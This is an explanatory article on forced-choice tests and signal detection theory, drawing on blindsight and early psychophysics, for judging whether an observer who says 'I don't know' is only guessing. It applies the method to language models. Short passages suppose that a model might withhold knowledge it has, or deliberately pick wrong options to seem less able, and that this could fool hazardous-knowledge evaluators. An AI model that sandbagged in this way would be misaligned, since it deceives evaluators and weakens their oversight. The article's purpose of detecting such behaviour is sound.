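# Forced-choice and signal-detection tests of whether a system that says "I don't know" is only guessing

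## What a statement of ignorance can mean

A forced-choice test makes a person or system pick one of several options on every question, including those they say they cannot answer. Psychologists have used such tests since the nineteenth century to find out whether people who report perceiving nothing are only guessing. Researchers can run the same check on a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text.

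The best-known case from perception is DB, a patient who had lost his right visual cortex to surgery and reported seeing nothing to the left of where he was looking. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light in this blind region and asked DB to guess where it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he reached with a finger, its position corresponded very clearly to the target's, especially for larger stimuli, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. DB had thought his guesses were random, and Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight* reports that his success astonished him.

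A language model could show the same pattern. Suppose a user asks a model where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, and it replies "I don't know." The user then lists four towns, says that one is correct, and requires the model to choose. The model picks the right town. One correct pick means little, because random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. But if the model replied "I don't know" to 100 such questions and then picked correctly on 55 of them, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

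A *disclaimer* is any response in which the observer reports not knowing the answer or not perceiving the stimulus, including choosing an "I don't know" option. A *forced answer* is the one the observer gives when it isn't allowed to decline. *Residual competence* is accuracy above the guessing level on the questions or trials that drew a disclaimer. DB had residual competence for the positions of lights, and the imagined model has it for the birthplaces of botanists.

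### Four explanations

An observer, human or machine, that says "I don't know" may be telling the truth. It has no information about the answers, and its good score is luck. This explanation is the easiest to rule out, because a guesser's accuracy approaches chance as the number of questions grows, provided that the experimenter fixed that number beforehand rather than stopping when the score looked good.

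A statement of ignorance can also mean that the observer has some knowledge, but too little to meet its own standard for claiming any. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, illustrates this with a task in which a person says whether a faint line is present and then, either way, guesses whether it was horizontal or vertical. The line may leave an impression too weak for the person to say "yes" but strong enough to make the guess more likely to be right. Phillips thinks blindsight, DB's condition, is an example of this. In his view, patients have very poor conscious vision that they do not acknowledge as seeing.

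Alternatively, the knowledge may guide choices without informing the report at all. Brogaard and Gatzia defend this reading of the same patients in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*. They write that a healthy person's brain sorts a visual signal into a category and places the result in visual working memory, where it is directly available for decisions and speech. A blindsight patient lacks this direct access, though a forced choice can still draw on the information.

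The last possibility is that the observer knows the answer and withholds it. A person might do this to seem more impaired than they are, and a model might do it because its instructions or training favour appearing less able. Forced answers do not always expose withholding, because an observer hiding knowledge can choose wrong options on purpose. Doing this too often can push the score below chance, which is a sign of knowledge.

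Weak knowledge and unreported knowledge are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both go with a sincere disclaimer and both predict a forced-choice score above chance, so that score alone cannot distinguish them. If the knowledge is weak, a single signal feeds both the choice and the report, but the report requires a stronger signal. An observer persuaded to be bolder should then start to say "yes" on the right occasions. If the knowledge is unreported, the signal does not reach the report, so a bolder observer would say "yes" more often without getting better at saying it when something is there.

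Different explanations can also apply to different questions on the same test. The model that scored 55 out of 100 with four options might have leaned slightly towards the right answer on nearly every question. Or it might have known 40 answers and guessed blindly on the other 60, getting about 15 of those right. The total would be the same, but in the second case the model knew the answers to 40 of the questions on which it said "I don't know", and the statement was accurate only for the other 60.

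### What forcing the choice does

*Blindsight in hindsight* (Weiskrantz, 2010) describes forced choice, the method Weiskrantz used with DB, as the one researchers are obliged to use with animals. A monkey cannot say what it sees, so an experimenter offers it alternatives and watches which one it takes. Monkeys without a visual cortex had already passed such tests, but neurologists, who relied mostly on what patients told them, commonly held that people with the same damage were completely blind. Part of this apparent difference between the species came from how each had been examined. When DB was tested in the same way as the monkeys, he showed some of the same abilities.

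Perception researchers often use "forced choice" more narrowly. Phillips reserves it for tasks in which the stimulus appears in one of several places or intervals of time and the observer says which. If there is a single stimulus and the observer must choose between labels, such as "horizontal" and "vertical", he calls this a "forced response". The distinction matters because an observer comparing two intervals can pick whichever seemed to contain more, even when neither seemed to contain anything worth mentioning, so their caution about claiming to see something hardly affects the score. A multiple-choice question put to a language model fits neither definition exactly, but it also requires an answer, which is the feature that matters most here.

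The other advantage of the method is that guessing has a known expected score. Someone who picks at random will, in the long run, be right on 25% of four-option questions and 50% of two-option questions. This *nominal chance level* is one divided by the number of options. Real scores scatter around it, but on 100 four-option questions a pure guesser will get 35 or more right less than one time in fifty. Open questions have no such baseline, because it is hard to say how often a model that knew nothing about the botanist would name the right birthplace unprompted. The baseline holds only if the options contain no clues to the answer. If one of the four towns was founded after the botanist's death, anyone who notices this can rule it out and has a one-in-three chance of being right, even without knowing where the botanist was born. The score that an observer can reach without the knowledge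 under test is the *effective chance level*, and a model must score above this level to show residual competence.

Saying "I don't know" does not correspond to a fixed score on a forced-choice test because it is a decision that the available evidence falls short of some standard, and that standard can change even when the evidence does not. For example, a pupil who loses a mark for each wrong answer leaves more blanks than one who does not, although the penalty does not change what the pupil knows. In DB's case, the question "Do you see it?" leaves open what counts as seeing, and a patient who compares the blind side with the good side may reasonably say no to something faint and strange. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical treatment of such decisions, has separate measures for the quality of the evidence, called sensitivity (d′), and the standard, called the criterion (c).

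How much people appear to know therefore depends on the task they are given. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) re-examined a finding that speech-recognition software could decode distorted voice commands that human listeners apparently could not. Nobody in the earlier research managed to transcribe the hidden messages, and the researchers called the recordings unintelligible to humans. Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments on recordings made by the same method, recruiting 100 people for each, and replaced transcription with easier tasks. Some listeners heard a clip played forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. Others supplied the last word of a familiar phrase or solved a simple sum posed in the recording. People could do these tasks even when they could not easily transcribe the clips. The earlier result was a sound measure of transcription,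 but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of comprehension.

### From Peirce and Jastrow to two thresholds

In the first recorded experiment of this kind, people compared pressures on a fingertip. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow presented it to the National Academy of Sciences in October 1884. They challenged a doctrine of the time, that two sensations must differ by some minimum amount before anyone can tell them apart. They reasoned that if such a minimum existed, people comparing two pressures that differed by less than it should be wrong as often as right. Otherwise, they should be right more often than wrong however small the difference, by a margin that shrinks predictably as the difference does.

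Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, used an adapted post-office scale that pressed on the subject's finger from behind a screen. On each trial the operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which. A shuffled pack of red and black cards decided the order, so the subject could not predict it. The differences ranged from 0.5% to 6% of the load. After every judgment the subject rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference and "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

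Peirce and Jastrow were the only subjects, and they rated their confidence as zero, the lowest level, on most of their judgments. Peirce gave that rating on 706 of 1,125 trials and was wrong on 270 of them (38%), whereas guessing would have made him wrong on about half. Jastrow was wrong on 30% of his zero-confidence trials in one series and on about a third in another with smaller weights. They described such judgments as "correct three times out of five", even though the man making them had just declared that he had no basis for them.

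Each set of 25 trials in the paper held 12 of one order and 13 of the other, so a subject who kept count could beat even odds without feeling anything. According to a footnote, the subject in some later sessions had fallen into an unconscious habit of doing this. But counting cannot explain the whole result. Even someone who counted perfectly and learned the right answer after every trial would reach only about 61% on such a set, and Jastrow was right on two thirds or more of his zero-confidence trials.

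Two further details favour the idea of weak knowledge measured against a movable standard. First, the confidence marks were crude but tracked accuracy. Peirce's error rate fell from 38% at zero to 18%, 10% and 3% as his marks rose. Second, when Jastrow moved on to the series with smaller weights, the share of trials he marked zero rose from 57% to 93%, although practice had improved his discrimination. Smaller differences would have lowered his confidence in any case, but the paper's explanation is that he no longer had the feel of the largest weight fresh in his memory. What he called "no confidence" therefore depended partly on which other weights he had recently felt. Peirce and Jastrow also wrote that a zero did not mean that the subject had no sensation of preference whatever, only that he noticed none when attending to his feelings as closely as he conveniently could.

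Boris Sidis, writing in 1898, drew a bolder conclusion from similar results. His subjects complained that they could not see what he was showing them, yet they guessed its identity well above chance, and he took this as evidence of a "secondary subwaking self". Phillips recounts that by 1960 detection theorists such as Eriksen were replying that the subjects had seen the stimuli weakly and had been unwilling to say so. Weiskrantz's procedure with his patients recorded both the forced answer and the patient's own report of seeing. *A little history goes a long way* credits him with introducing "commentary keys", which the patient pressed after the forced answer on every trial to indicate whether he had seen anything.

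*Priming with and without awareness* (Cheesman and Merikle, 1984) is the source of the terms most researchers now use for the gap. The *subjective threshold* is the level of stimulation at which observers say they are only guessing. The *objective threshold* is the level at which they actually perform at chance. Between the two thresholds, people say they are guessing but perform better than chance, as in the zero-confidence trials of 1884.

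The subjective threshold depends on the observer's standard for claiming to perceive something, and the objective threshold depends on how many trials the experimenter runs. An observer who is right 52% of the time on a two-option task can't be distinguished from a guesser over 100 trials, but can be over 10,000. Peirce and Jastrow would have denied that an objective threshold exists, since on their account accuracy falls to chance only when the difference between the stimuli disappears. Researchers still disagreed about which threshold to use twenty years after Cheesman and Merikle. In *Unconscious perception* (2004), Holender and Duscherer replied to colleagues who accepted only the objective detection threshold as a convincing place to demonstrate perception without awareness, and they disputed both that model and the subjective-threshold model.

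### Disclaimers from language models

Tests of a language model usually have no stimulus to dim, but they can ask about more or less obscure facts, which gives a rough counterpart to the two thresholds. As the questions get more obscure, the model starts to say that it does not know, and its forced answers may not drop to chance until later. The two points need not coincide. Lepori and Firestone were concerned that insensitive tests underrate people, and in a footnote they left open whether similar considerations apply to tests of what machines perceive.

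People treat a model's "I don't know" as evidence that it lacks the knowledge. An evaluator checking for hazardous knowledge may ask for it, get "I don't know", and record that the knowledge is absent. That record is wrong if the model would have chosen the right option most of the time in a forced-choice test, and a user who finds a better way of asking may get what the evaluator did not. The disclaimer also matters for judging honesty. It is false if the model knows the answer and is withholding it, but arguably reasonable if the model only leans slightly towards one of four options. A developer who trains a model not to say "I don't know" in the second case might end up with one that asserts its hunches as facts.

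## Separating sensitivity from caution with signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides between two possibilities using unreliable evidence. It helps distinguish weak knowledge from unreported knowledge because it uses a person's yes-or-no reports to predict how well they should do when forced to choose.

### Evidence, criterion and the two formulas

Suppose the faint line from the earlier example appears on the screen in 100 of 200 trials, in random order, and after each trial the observer says "yes" (there was a line) or "no". The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence for a line, expressed as a single number. The amount varies even between identical screens, because attention drifts and the nervous system is noisy, so a blank screen sometimes produces more evidence than a real line. Gustav Fechner proposed something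 similar in 1860 for how heavy weights feel, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. On this view, an observer who gets a trial wrong may not have been guessing, because the evidence on that trial may have pointed to the wrong answer.

Over many trials, the evidence from blank screens forms a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the evidence from lines forms a second one with a higher mean. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same standard deviation, and sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between their means in units of that standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can't tell lines from blanks. The observer in this example has d′ = 1, so the curves overlap a good deal.

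The observer says "yes" if the evidence is above a criterion and "no" otherwise. The criterion has no single correct place, and instructions can move it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed people's willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

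If the mean for blanks is 0 and the mean for lines is 1, the neutral point is 0.5, where the two curves cross and the evidence favours neither answer. The measure c is the distance from the neutral point to the observer's criterion, and positive values mean caution about saying "yes". This observer has c = 1 and so says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds 1.5. That happens on 31% of trials with a line (*hits*) and 7% of trials with a blank (*false alarms*).

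An experimenter sees only the two percentages and has to work backwards from them. The function z makes this possible by turning a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

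d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

These formulas follow from the picture. If the criterion is at k, then z(F) = −k, because blanks have mean 0, and z(H) = d′ − k, because lines have mean d′. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k, so d′ does not depend on the observer's caution. In the example, z(0.31) is about −0.5 and z(0.07) is about −1.5, so d′ = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 and c = −½(−0.5 − 1.5) = 1.

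Both formulas need a false-alarm rate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a memory test in which a participant says "yes" to all 25 faces studied earlier. The participant could have perfect memory, or could have total amnesia and a habit of saying "yes". Distinguishing the two requires a test that includes new faces. An evaluator who counts only how often a language model declines answerable questions has a similar problem, because they have no rate for unanswerable questions to compare it with.

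The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. They report that most researchers take d′ to be 0 when both rates are 0. This convention is misleading for disclaimers, because an observer who says "no" on every trial provides no information about d′, and setting it to 0 treats a very high criterion as ignorance.

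### Denying most stimuli without being ignorant of them

Over the 200 trials, the cautious observer is right 124 times (62%), with 31 hits and 93 blanks correctly called blank. The observer also denied seeing 69 of the 100 lines, so a reader of the reports might conclude that those lines left no trace.

Now the experimenter shows the same observer two screens on each trial, one with a line and one blank, and asks which had the line. The observer can pick whichever produced more evidence, and the criterion plays no part. The choice is right if the evidence from the line minus the evidence from the blank is above zero. This difference has a mean of d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up (1 + 1 = 2). The proportion correct is therefore

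p = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For d′ = 1 this is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

About half of the rise from 62% to 76% comes from removing the observer's caution. If the observer moved the criterion to the neutral point, they would say "yes" to 69% of lines and 31% of blanks, and their yes-no score would be 69%. The rest of the rise comes from having a second screen to compare with the first. Neither part requires knowledge that the observer lacked in the yes-no task.

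Suppose the experimenter could keep only the pairs in which both screens produced evidence below 1.5, so that the observer would have said "no" to each screen separately. The model predicts that the observer would still choose correctly on 71% of these pairs. One weak signal combined with a strict standard is enough to produce this residual competence.

The prediction depends on the evidence being graded. Some rival theories hold that a stimulus that fails to cross a threshold leaves no evidence, so an observer who misses it can only guess. *Contrast discrimination* describes an experiment by Swets and colleagues that tested this by asking observers which of four time intervals contained a visual target, then asking for a second choice. If a missed target left no evidence, the second choice after a wrong first one would be right a third of the time. The observers did better than that, as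 signal detection theory predicts (for d′ = 1, its simple model gives about 55%). But the simple model did not fit the results exactly, and Swets and colleagues had to suppose that evidence becomes more variable as it gets stronger.

### Bias in forced choice, and more than two options

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the proportion correct in a forced-choice task measures sensitivity free of response bias if the observer has no prior preference among the alternatives, but observers often do. Suppose the observer with d′ = 1 favours the first of two intervals and chooses the second only if its evidence is greater by more than one unit. This observer will be right on 92% of trials when the line is in the first interval and 50% when it is in the second. The overall score is 71%, compared with 76% without this bias. A language model that tends to pick option A would lose accuracy in the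 same way.

There is a correction for this. The experimenter counts "first" as a hit when the line was in the first interval and as a false alarm when it was in the second, and then divides the usual difference by √2:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

In the example, z(0.92) is about 1.41 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ is 1 again. However, this correction assumes that a shifted criterion caused the preference. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) re-analysed published two-alternative data, found that such order effects were strong and common, and considered a model in which observers are sometimes undecided instead. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) adds a zone of indifference in which the observer guesses. If observers behave this way, the corrected d′ is only approximate. Putting the right answer in each position equally often, and reporting accuracy for each position,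 at least makes the bias visible.

The √2 conversion applies only to forced choice in Phillips's narrow sense, with both cases present on every trial. Peters, Ro and Lau, in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, complain that many researchers no longer follow this definition. If an observer must say whether a single shape is a square or a diamond, d′ measures the distance between a square and a diamond, which may be quite different from that between a square and a blank.

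With M options, the right one has to beat M − 1 wrong ones. If the right option's evidence has the value x, each wrong option falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do so with probability Φ(x) raised to the power M − 1. Averaging this over the possible values of x gives

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of x. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, evaluated this integral and gave an approximation that is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. With d′ = 1, an unbiased observer scores 63% on three options, 55% on four and 49% on five.

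The imagined language model that picked the right town for 55 of 100 botanists would therefore have a d′ of about 1 on those questions. That describes its performance fairly if it slightly favoured the right town on every question and the options contained no clues to the answer. If it could reliably answer 40 questions and guessed on the other 60, a d′ of 1 doesn't describe its performance on either set.

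### The ROC curve

To test the theory's assumptions, an experimenter needs more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, measured at different criteria. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. An observer with d′ = 0 stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, wherever they set the criterion. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner. The area under the curve equals the proportion correct in an unbiased two-alternative forced choice, which is 0.76 for d′ = 1.

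One way to trace the curve is to repeat the yes-no test with different instructions, payoffs or proportions of lines. Confidence ratings are cheaper, since they collect several criteria in one session. Suppose the observer rates each screen "sure present", "maybe present", "maybe absent" or "sure absent". The experimenter first counts only "sure present" as a "yes" and works out the two rates, then counts "maybe present" as well, and so on. A scale with four levels gives three points:

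| Ratings counted as "yes" | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure present | 31% | 7% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Sure or maybe present | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All except sure absent | 93% | 69% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These are the rates for d′ = 1 and three evenly spaced criteria. The top row is the cautious observer's yes-no performance, so this observer's plain "no" covers the other three ratings. Of the 69 lines that got a "no", 38 would get "maybe present", compared with 24 of the 93 blanks that got a "no", so the ratings recover information that the plain "no" left out.

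The difference between z(H) and z(F) is 1 in every row, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this slope equals the standard deviation for blanks divided by the standard deviation for lines, so it shows whether the two curves have the same spread.

### When the two spreads differ

The two spreads often differ. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, analysed 11 datasets from visual detection tasks, with 1,152 people in all. Using confidence ratings, they estimated that the spread for trials with a stimulus was on average about 1.5 times the spread for trials without one. Using response times, they estimated a ratio of about 1.4. In memory tests, the ratio for studied to new items is usually around 1.3, according to *Kelley’s Paradox and strength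 skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*.

Unequal spreads make d′ depend on the criterion after all. Let blanks have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let lines have mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the criterion at k, z(F) is still −k, but z(H) is now (μ − k)/σ, and the usual formula gives

d′ = μ/σ + k(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is above 1, d′ increases with k, so a more cautious observer appears more sensitive. Miyoshi and colleagues give an example in which μ and σ are both 1.5. A strict criterion (k = 1) yields a d′ of 1.33 and a lenient one (k = −1) yields 0.67, although the underlying evidence is identical. If μ is 0.5 instead, the lenient criterion yields a d′ of exactly 0, even though the observer can detect the stimulus.

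The remedy is a measure called d_a, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads:

d_a = μ/√[(1 + σ²)/2]

In the example with μ = 1.5, d_a is 1.18 wherever the criterion is. Estimating d_a requires several points on the ROC curve. In the detection data, the ordinary d′ was on average 29% higher than the d_a from confidence ratings and 36% higher than the d_a from response times. Unequal spread may not account for all of the difference. Miyoshi and colleagues note that ratings and response times often carry less information about accuracy than the theory predicts, which also lowers d_a.

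Forced choice avoids the difficulty. The difference between a line's evidence and a blank's has a variance of 1 + σ², so the proportion correct is Φ(d_a/√2), and converting a two-alternative score with the ordinary formula returns d_a. This value should be compared with the d_a from the yes-no task, because comparing it with the yes-no d′ would mislead in either direction. In Miyoshi and colleagues' example, the forced-choice value is 1.18. The lenient observer has a yes-no d′ of 0.67 and so seems to know more than the yes-no reports show, while the strict observer, with a d′ of 1.33, seems to know less. People who deny seeing things usually have strict criteria, so for them a σ above 1 is more likely to hide a forced-choice advantage than to create one.

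### Comparing the two tasks

To find out whether caution explains a gap between reports and choices, an experimenter runs a yes-no task and a forced-choice task with the same stimuli and puts both scores on the d′ scale:

d′ from yes-no = z(H) − z(F)

d′ from two-alternative forced choice = √2 × z(p)

With more than two options, the integral above replaces the second formula. Both formulas give d′ = 1 for the cautious observer, the second because z(0.76) is about 0.71. A strict criterion fully explains why the observer denied seeing 69% of the lines but then chose correctly 76% of the time. If the observer were persuaded to say "yes" more readily, the yes-no results would move along the ROC curve for d′ = 1, where the hit rate is always higher than the false-alarm rate.

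Another observer might give the same yes-no answers but choose correctly 90% of the time, which would give a forced-choice d′ of 1.81. No criterion applied to evidence with a d′ of 1 can produce that score, so caution alone does not explain the result.

A strict criterion makes the yes-no estimate of d′ imprecise because the estimate rests on few false alarms. With 100 lines and 100 blanks, the cautious observer's d′ of 1 has a standard error of about 0.23, compared with about 0.14 for 200 forced choices. The two estimates would have to differ by roughly 0.5 to be significantly different at the usual 95% level, so finding no significant difference in a small experiment is only weak evidence that they are equal.

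When the values differ, the model with equal variances and a single source of evidence has failed, which can happen in several ways. The forced choice may draw on information that the report cannot use, as Brogaard and Gatzia's account of blindsight would suggest. An unsteady criterion could also produce the difference. If the criterion varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, this variation would add to the noise in the evidence and lower the cautious observer's yes-no d′ from 1 to about 0.71, while the forced-choice value would stay at 1. The tasks may also make different demands. For example, an observer might do worse on the forced choice because they must remember the first interval while watching the second.

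The √2 advantage is an empirical claim. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney doubted it enough to re-analyse seventeen earlier experiments and run a new one in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*. Langley (2006) writes in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* that the predicted advantage holds when people have to detect a stimulus but sometimes fails when they have to tell two stimuli apart.

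Memory researchers have found that a mismatch between yes-no and forced-choice results can disappear under a different model. *Separating sensitivity from response bias* (Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues, 2002) applied several models to both kinds of recognition test. The traditional model distorted the estimates of accuracy, but under two-factor models, accuracy did not differ between the tests. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber) compared rival models, including one in which the studied items are a mixture of two groups with different average strengths. The language model that knows 40 answers and guesses 60 would be an extreme example of such a mixture.

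Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition receiver operating characteristic asymmetry*, points out that an asymmetric ROC curve could mean either that memories of studied items are noisier than those of new ones or that studied items carry extra useful information. The asymmetry therefore does not settle which of these models is right. He used the two accounts to predict scores on a three-option test of novelty, where extra noise should lower scores and extra information should raise them.

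Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, compared forced-choice and yes-no performance in two macaques whose left primary visual cortex they had removed. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no target, and on those the monkey earned a reward by keeping its eyes still. Each monkey did both tasks in the same session, with the same targets. The researchers varied how often a target appeared to shift the monkeys' criteria and trace ROC curves. The yes-no curve for the damaged side was asymmetric, so they used d_a instead of d′.

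On the damaged side, both monkeys were significantly more sensitive in forced choice than in yes-no, although their yes-no sensitivity was still above zero. Excessive caution could not have caused this gap, because the monkeys leaned towards "yes" on that side, clearly in one animal and less certainly in the other. Yoshida and Isa then repeated the tests with very faint targets on the healthy side and found no significant difference between the tasks. The tasks made the same demands on both sides, so differences in those demands are unlikely to explain the gap. A criterion that had become less steady for the damaged side only could still explain it. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997) had already reported a similar gap in a human patient, but not in people with normal vision.

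## Blindsight and whether a denial is only caution

The human patient with the same gap is a man known as GY. When he was eight, he lost almost all the primary visual cortex (V1) in the left half of his brain because of a traffic accident. V1, at the back of the head, receives most of what the eyes send to the cortex, and its left half handles everything to the right of where a person is looking. GY says he has lost all vision on that side, and Phillips quotes him recalling that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". People with blindsight have this kind of damage and deny seeing things in the affected part of their visual field, but do better than chance when they have to choose.

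Some people with such damage score no better than chance. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports the scores of twelve people, each blind in half of the visual field, on four two-option tests, which involved detecting a stimulus and judging emotion, gender and shape. All the scores were between 44% and 55%, and none differed significantly from chance. As far as those tests could show, these patients' denials were correct.

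DB did much better. After the pointing test, Weiskrantz and his colleagues (1974) asked him to choose between an X and an O, or a horizontal and a vertical line. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that he scored well above chance, and higher with larger stimuli. But Weiskrantz later concluded that DB could not recognise shapes. When the figures contained lines at the same angles, his score fell to chance, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. He had probably been telling the X from the O by the slant of the X's lines.

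*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* reports a later two-interval test in which DB reliably detected a small striped patch of 7% contrast in his blind field but was at chance with the same patch in his sighted field. He could detect 8% contrast on the blind side, compared with 12% on the sighted side. This doesn't look like a weaker form of ordinary vision. However, Phillips points out that metal clips in DB's brain have prevented anyone from mapping the damage, and that DB later seemed to recover some sight.

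GY's damage is better documented. In 1997, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals and asked him which interval it was. When he knew where the circle would appear, he was right on 98 of 100 trials at one position and 97 of 100 at another. He reported awareness on 65% of trials at the first position and 62% at the second. Even if all his errors came on trials where he denied awareness, he was right on 33 of those 35 trials at the first position and 35 of 38 at the second.

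### The same targets in two tasks

Even with scores this high, a patient's denial may be only caution. In 1983, Campion, Latto and Smith argued that blindsight was only degraded vision combined with different decision criteria. Doctors map a blind region by asking a yes-no question ("Do you see it?"), but the experiments that reveal blindsight mostly use forced choice. The patient's standard for saying "yes" therefore affects only the yes-no result.

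Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey (1997) tested this explanation by giving GY and controls with normal vision a yes-no task and a two-interval forced-choice task with the same static targets. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, stress that the yes-no measurements came from a full ROC analysis, so unequal spreads should not have distorted them. In the controls, and in GY's good field, sensitivity was the same in both tasks once the √2 advantage of forced choice was removed. In GY's blind field, sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice, a difference that no fixed criterion can produce.

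The following year, Azzopardi and Cowey compared static and moving targets. GY was extremely cautious in the yes-no task, with c at 1.867, and almost unbiased in forced choice. They noted that a difference in bias this large could produce a blindsight-like gap in percentage correct between the two tasks if d′ was above about 1. With d′ at exactly 1, an observer this cautious would say "yes" to about 9% of targets and 1% of blanks, and so get 54% of yes-no answers correct, barely above chance. The same observer would get 76% correct in forced choice.

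For moving targets, GY's sensitivity did not differ between the tasks, so caution was enough to explain the gap. For static targets, his sensitivity did differ, as it had in 1997. His results in the same blind field therefore support Campion and his colleagues for moving targets but contradict them for static ones. Differences in target strength may explain part of this contrast. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (2001) notes that researchers had not always made moving and static stimuli equally detectable for people with normal vision. But a weaker target should lower sensitivity in both tasks, so target strength alone would not explain why sensitivity differed between them.

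The 1998 study also included a "yes or guess" task, in which GY said "yes" if he saw a target and otherwise guessed whether there had been one. Being allowed to guess moved his criterion by nearly two standard deviations and almost eliminated his bias, although he was still judging a single interval.

### An unsteady criterion

In 2001, Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY's criterion for static targets might wander from trial to trial. Such variation lowers only the yes-no d′. If its standard deviation is s (in the same units as d′), then

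measured d′ = true d′/√(1 + s²)

For forced choice to look twice as sensitive as yes-no, s would have to be about 1.7. That is a lot of variation in the criterion, but GY's answers gave some evidence of it, because they depended on his previous answers in the way a poorly controlled criterion would produce.

Azzopardi and Cowey based this on a theory in which people adjust their criterion by two mechanisms. The first pulls the criterion back towards the average of recent evidence. The second shifts it after each answer so that a "yes" makes another "yes" more likely, which helps because objects tend to stay put. If the two are out of balance, the criterion never settles. Phillips adds that a steady criterion also requires relevant past experience, which a blindsight patient may lack because he relies on the intact part of his visual field in daily life.

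Michel and Lau object that this should have made the criterion unsteady for moving targets too. One possible reply is that GY may use motion in his blind field in everyday life and so have had more practice with it. They call this plausible but speculative, since there is no evidence that patients use the blind field that way. Their own explanation is that people normally keep their criterion steady by saying "yes" when they see the target. GY could do this with moving targets, which he sometimes experienced, but he had no such experience of static ones and had to keep trying new criteria.

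On either explanation, the difference between the tasks no longer proves that GY had two sources of information, because one source and an unsteady standard would be enough to produce it. The remaining disagreement is about why the standard was unsteady, and both explanations were proposed after the result was known.

### Relative blindsight in people with normal vision

Patients like GY are rare, so researchers have looked for something similar in healthy people. In 2006, Hakwan Lau, who also co-wrote the reply to Phillips, and Richard Passingham showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a second figure that partly hid it (a *mask*). As the delay before the mask increases, performance in this kind of task can get worse and then recover. This let them find two delays, 33 and 104 milliseconds, at which people were equally good at telling squares from diamonds but reported seeing the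 shape less often at the shorter delay. Lau and Passingham called this combination of equal performance and unequal reports of awareness *relative blindsight*.

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, objected that the shape and the mask fuse into what looks like a single object at 33 milliseconds but look separate at 104 milliseconds. Someone can work out from the fused object whether the shape was a square or a diamond and still be reluctant to say that they saw it. People may therefore have used different aspects of their experience to answer the question at the two delays. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the aspect people use *criterion content*. Peters and colleagues, including Lau, reply that later experiments found relative blindsight with stimuli better matched in this respect.

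Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment with a focus on response bias. They used four levels of difficulty and had people rate their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of saying "seen" or "guessed". When they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "seen", they found relative blindsight at the two easiest levels. It vanished when they counted every rating above 1 as "seen", and also when they measured performance with a true two-alternative forced choice. They then used signal detection theory to calculate bias-free measures of performance and awareness from the ratings, and found no sign that either could be high while the other was low. They concluded that blindsight in normal observers amounts to variation in response bias.

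Peters and colleagues answer with an analogy about body weight. Suppose more Americans than Hong Kong residents weigh over 200 pounds. If "overweight" meant over 600 pounds, almost nobody in either place would qualify, and if it meant over 50 pounds, almost everybody would. Either definition would hide the difference between the populations, even though nobody's weight had changed. In the same way, they argue, a difference in awareness can be real even though it shows up only at a reasonable criterion. They also say bias in the shape task is unlikely to have mattered, because a square and a diamond are about equally intense. They cite replications that matched performance on d′ instead of percentage correct.

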